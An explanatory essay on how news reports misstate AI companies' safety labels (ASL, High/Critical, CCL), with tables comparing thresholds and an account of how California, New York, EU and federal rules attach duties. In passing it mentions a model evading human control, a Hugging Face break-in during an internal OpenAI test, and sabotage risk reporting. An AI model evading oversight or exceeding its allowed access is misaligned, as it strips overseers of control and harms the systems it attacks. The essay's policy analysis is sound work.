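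Anthropic's labels invite a similar confusion. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Updates Its Responsible Scaling Policy With New Danger Thresholds* reports that Anthropic "grades its models on a scale called AI Safety Levels". A reader could take this to mean that a model at ASL-3 is safer than one at ASL-2, or that it is more dangerous. AGORA, a database of AI policies, applies the label to standards in its description of the same policy, which Anthropic (2024) adopted that October: "Requires ASL-2 standards for current models". AI Productivity's description would have been fair a year earlier, when ASL still referred to models as well, but the update it was reporting ended that use.

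Mistakes about status are harder to spot. On August 7, Axios correctly reported that OpenAI could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, but then called this "a designation". SecurityBrief Asia reported more carefully that month that OpenAI had not yet definitively classified the model. Axios's mistake did little harm, since OpenAI tightened its controls either way, but anyone who dated the designation to August 7 would be 25 days early.

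Summaries can also make a rule sound broader than it is. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* states that no Google model can be broadly deployed until an internal body approves a safety case. Google's current framework calls for a safety case only when a model has reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL). People who relied on the summary would believe that Google had made a formal safety argument for every Gemini release.

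The table gives an accurate version of each claim, based on the company's own documents.

| Source | What the company's document supports | Accurate wording |
|---|---|---|
| AI Productivity, on the October 2024 policy | A safeguard standard | Anthropic requires all its current models to meet the ASL-2 standards. |
| Blockchain News, on a post of February 5, 2026 | A precautionary designation | OpenAI is treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it can't rule out that level of capability. |
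| Axios, August 7, 2026 | A failure to rule out | OpenAI can't rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra and is adding protections while it runs more tests. |
| Axios, September 1, 2026 | A capability finding and a judgment about safeguards | Astra has reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity capability, and OpenAI considers its safeguards sufficient for release. |
| ThaiCERT, September 4, 2026 | A capability finding | OpenAI has found that Astra has Critical cybersecurity capability, the highest level in its framework. |
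| Fadilpašić, September 4, 2026 | A deployment decision | OpenAI releases Astra with its advanced cybersecurity uses restricted. |
| ConductAtlas, undated | A rule for deployment decisions | Google must approve a safety case before it broadly releases a model that has reached a CCL. |

Some reports are accurate. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold* uses the phrase "cybersecurity capability level" and gives both parts of the definition. On September 10, Campus Technology described the capability, the access restrictions and the work OpenAI did between the finding and the release, under the heading "A Release that Wasn't Automatic".

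### Why the companies' levels don't line up

An accurate report about one company becomes misleading when someone compares it with another company's label. The natural labels to compare are ASL-3, OpenAI's High in biology and Google's CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, because all three concern help with weapons of mass destruction.

| | ASL-3 (Anthropic) | High in biology and chemistry (OpenAI) | CBRN CCL (Google) |
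|---|---|---|---|
| What the label names | Protections | A capability threshold | A capability level |
| Threat | Making or obtaining, and deploying, known chemical or biological weapons | Creating known biological or chemical threats | CBRN attacks that add expected harm at severe scale |
| Who gets the help | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |
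| Compared with | No stated baseline | Tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |
| What follows | Anthropic maintains or improves the protections | Security controls during development, and sufficient safeguards before release | Recommended security level 2+, and a safety case before outside release |

Anthropic's label doesn't describe a threat or the people involved, so the column for Anthropic takes both from the threshold for which the company now plans ASL-3 protections.

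The differences between the rows can change how a model is classified. Suppose a model can guide a science graduate through growing a known pathogen but gives no useful help with spreading it. It would probably be High at OpenAI, whose definition covers creating the threat. It might fall short of Anthropic's threshold, which also covers deploying the weapon, but Anthropic could still give it ASL-3 protections as a precaution. Google would assess how much expected harm the model adds. If most attackers fail at spreading the pathogen, the model might add very little and so fall below the CCL. The same model could therefore correctly be rated High, protected under ASL-3 and placed below Google's CCL.

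The companies also describe potential attackers differently. OpenAI and Anthropic describe their training, while Google describes their resources. A skilled microbiologist working alone on a small budget could fit Google's description but isn't a novice, while a rich group with no scientific experience could be novices who don't fit Google's description.

These differences undermine any claim that one company "reached a higher level" than another. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had dangerous CBRN capabilities. Six months later, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached even the company's CBRN alert threshold, using a method it had just changed to estimate real-world harm more directly. Opus 4 might have been the more dangerous model, but readers can't conclude that from the labels.

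Comparing policies part by part works better. METR checked which elements appear in companies' safety policies and found conditions for halting development in eight policies and a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities in seven. This compares the same kind of thing at each company, though it doesn't show whose model is most dangerous or how strict each condition is.

### Where the cyber thresholds agree

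The companies' thresholds are more alike for cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) finds that members' thresholds tend to cover models that significantly help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and models that carry out whole attacks without human intervention. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-days as a major step up.

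This agreement is useful because it means the companies are watching for roughly the same dangers, but the same level name can mean different things at different companies. Microsoft and OpenAI both have High and Critical levels for cybersecurity and define them differently. Microsoft calls a model Critical if it meaningfully helps a low-skilled person find and exploit major vulnerabilities, while OpenAI does so only if the model can attack hardened systems without a person guiding it.

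Microsoft could apply the label Critical to a model that guides a beginner through exploiting a serious flaw, with the beginner carrying out each step, but OpenAI could rate the same model High at most because it relies on a person throughout. The headline "Microsoft and OpenAI both have Critical models" would put such a model in the same class as Astra, which broke into a hardened browser with almost no human help.

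Numbered labels can mislead as easily as verbal ones. Meta's "Cyber 2" covers automated discovery and exploitation of critical zero-days, and "Cyber 3" covers large-scale fraud and scams. These are different kinds of harm, so a model that reached Cyber 3 would not necessarily be more capable than one that reached Cyber 2.

The Forum's table of its members' thresholds includes an entry for Anthropic on sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks. The wording matches a passage in Anthropic's October 2024 policy, where the company lists cyber operations as a capability to investigate and says the exact threshold and required safeguards are "not clear at present". That policy therefore set no cyber threshold and no safeguards that would follow from crossing one, but someone using the table might reasonably ask when an Anthropic model will cross it.

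The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that several thresholds depend on help being "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and that companies have to decide for themselves what these words mean. It also says that testers give models different tools and instructions, which makes scores hard to compare. Of nine public tests that its report lists, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have only SWE-bench Verified in common. That test measures how well a model fixes bugs in ordinary software, so it is at best indirect evidence about attacks.

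### What the laws attach duties to

Williams and Freund point out that company frameworks have been a foundation for regulation, including in California. Lawmakers adopted the idea of a published framework but not the labels companies use in theirs.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) places its central duty on the developer. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. New York's RAISE Act is similar. From January 2027, it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

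Companies can voluntarily use the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter commit to adopting their own framework and to reporting on each covered model before they put it on the European market. Duties in California and Europe therefore apply to both the developer's framework and particular models or releases.

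None of the three texts uses the labels ASL, High, Critical or CCL. Which models they cover depends largely on the computing power used in training, and the laws describe danger in terms of potential harm. California's law broadly defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The July 2026 text of *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a federal bill, uses the same figures.

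Another federal proposal follows the same pattern. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a 269-page draft that would require large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" and obtain a form of outside audit. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis from the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that this draft leaves out the phrase "single incident". This small change matters because a risk of three separate attacks that kill 30 people each would fall outside the state definitions but could fall within the federal one.

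The phrase "catastrophic risk" can therefore mislead as easily as any label. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic uses it for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems. Anthropic says that it has not adopted any legal definition and that it addresses SB 53's terms in separate documents. If Anthropic concludes under its own policy that catastrophic risk is very low, that does not necessarily mean a model is very unlikely to contribute to 51 deaths.

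### How OpenAI turned its labels into legal terms

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet these laws. The document is OpenAI's required framework in California and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. It shows how much has to change when a company uses its label in a legal document.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | High, Critical | Tier 1, Tier 2, Tier 3 |
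| Severe harm | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident |
| Areas | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | CBRN, cyber offense, harmful manipulation, loss of control |

In biology and cybersecurity, the descriptions of Tiers 2 and 3 are very close to those of High and Critical. But the definition of severe harm is much broader, starting at a small fraction of the deaths or damage. OpenAI set the High threshold to identify models that could contribute to thousands of deaths, and it is far from clear that the same threshold identifies every model that could contribute to 51 deaths.

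Tier 1 covers some of the capabilities below that line. A Tier 1 model in cyber offense may give material technical help to people already running an attack with known methods. Such a model has no label under the Preparedness Framework, but a criminal group could conceivably use that help in an attack that does $1 billion in damage. A model described as "below High" could therefore still pose a catastrophic risk under California law.

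The match is looser in the other areas. The Critical label for AI self-improvement concerns fully automating AI research. Tier 3 for loss of control covers a model that outperforms the most expert humans on most complex projects and can't be reliably caught evading human control. A model could plausibly reach either without the other, so its label alone doesn't establish its legal tier.

The legal document makes some distinctions clearer. OpenAI explains that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It bases deployment on residual risk, and won't release a model if that risk is too high unless it adds safeguards that reduce it enough. It also records why it considers the risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. A regulator who gets this record can examine the threshold finding, the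 judgment about safeguards and the deployment decision separately, which the label "Critical" alone doesn't allow.

### If a law used a company's label as its trigger

Some lawmakers want more than published frameworks. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require developers to take part in a safety evaluation program before selling advanced models across state or national borders. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the Department of Energy would run the program, which would cover any developer whose systems exceeded a set amount of computing power.

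Congress could replace that trigger with the developer's own label and require approval for any model labeled Critical. This has some appeal because OpenAI identified Astra's abilities before anyone outside the company could, and a capability finding indicates danger much more directly than a measure of computing power does.

The rule would cover Astra, but it would miss an equally capable model from Anthropic or Google, because neither company uses the word "Critical". It could also cover a weaker model from Microsoft. Adding "or equivalent" would leave regulators to decide which ASL or CCL matches Critical, even though the labels differ in threat, attacker and baseline.

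Companies can also change or abolish their labels. If Congress had passed a law in 2025 requiring approval for models at ASL-4, the law would have relied on a level that Anthropic dropped in February 2026. Tying the law to the older version of the policy would not have solved the problem, because Anthropic had never clearly defined ASL-4.

If a label led to months of government review, companies would also have a reason to avoid using it. OpenAI had to use judgment to infer a finding about "many" hardened systems from successful attacks on a few targets. If that finding had meant a long review, OpenAI could have decided that it needed more evidence, kept Astra at "cannot rule out" and released it with the same safeguards. Extending the law to models whose developers can't rule out the threshold would remove that option, but a company might then stop testing before it found any reason for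 doubt.

Finally, the label describes the most a model can do, while the government would have to approve a particular release. Approving the default version of Astra would not settle whether vetted defenders should get the version that writes exploits. A rule that applied only from release would also not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during an internal OpenAI test of its models.

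Computing power is also an imperfect trigger. The Frontier Model Forum calls it the easiest threshold to measure but warns that more computing doesn't always mean more risk. The Forum suggests using computing power to choose which models to examine, then comparing each one with a reference model to see whether its abilities have materially changed.

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling this out had become "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. It is easier to judge whether one model is clearly more capable than another than whether a model could replace a junior researcher, so a company has less room to avoid reporting.

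A law could still use company labels well by requiring developers to report them to the government. Google already aims to inform government authorities when a model at a critical capability level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Congress could require every developer to report within days that a model has reached one of the developer's own thresholds, or that the developer can't rule this out. Approval to sell the model would depend on tests that the government defines. Companies would still have some reason not to report, but much less than if the report stopped them from selling the model.

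### The case for short labels

Insisting that everyone use labels precisely can keep warnings from reaching some people. Few people will read a system card, and a single alarming word can reach people who would ignore a careful paragraph. ThaiCERT published its bulletin three days after OpenAI announced the finding. It wrongly called Critical a risk level, but was right that organizations should prepare for changes in AI-driven attacks. That advice would hold even if OpenAI's safeguards worked perfectly, because other developers may build similar models and protect them less well.

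A short label also helps outsiders hold a company to its commitments. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until suitable controls are specified, so reporters could ask in August whether it had halted. If OpenAI had published only a long account of Astra's strengths and weaknesses, reporters would have had no obvious moment to ask.

These are good reasons to keep the labels, but they don't excuse the mistakes. Readers can't correct for the mistakes by discounting every warning, because not all of them exaggerate the danger. Blockchain News made a warning sound like good news, and Android Central overstated both the danger and the protection in one article. Accuracy often takes no extra space. "Capability level" has as many words as "threat level", and InfoQ's headline *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026)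 gives the model, the company, the label and the domain in 12 words.

### What a short statement needs

A headline can't carry everything, but the sentence or two beneath it should cover five points.

| Point | For Astra | What readers may assume without it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Cybersecurity | Astra is also Critical in biology, where OpenAI treats it as High |
| Status | OpenAI found that Astra had reached the threshold | OpenAI only failed to rule it out |
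| Configuration | With the right tools and access | The ordinary product will write exploits for anyone |
| Safeguards | OpenAI judged them sufficient and restricted advanced uses | Critical means too dangerous to release |
| Date | September 1, 2026 | The statement still holds after new tests or a new policy |

A 38-word statement can include all five: "On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra, given the right tools and access, had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity capability. OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for release and limited the most advanced uses to selected testers."

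The same points apply to a safeguard label such as ASL-3. For Claude Opus 4, an accurate statement would be: "In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that, without them, the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons." This wording makes clear that ASL-3 refers to the protections, and that Anthropic had not established that the model could give such help.

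The configuration matters even more when a company reports that a model is below a threshold, because a weak test setup can produce that result. Leaving out the configuration can also confuse readers about a positive result. Android Central correctly explains that the public version of Astra won't create exploits, then reports Astra's perfect score on a test of creating exploits. Both statements are true, but the score reflects the access that vetted defenders get.

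The date is easy to leave out because the documents look permanent. OpenAI (2026) changed the Astra system card on September 22 to note that it had updated some of its alignment tests, and a week later added an appendix about its always-running agents. A citation of "the Astra system card" without a date could refer to any of several versions.

Companies can best supply all five points, since reporters often stay close to the wording companies give them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* gave the domain, the threshold, the condition about tools and access, and the stronger protections in one short paragraph. But it left out that the most advanced cybersecurity work was open only to selected testers.

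OpenAI's written announcement of September 1 included the condition about tools and access in the same sentence as the finding, and Campus Technology repeated the condition. At a press briefing that day, Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, described Astra's abilities in nearly the same words but without the condition, at least as Axios quotes her. The rest of the Axios story doesn't mention it either.
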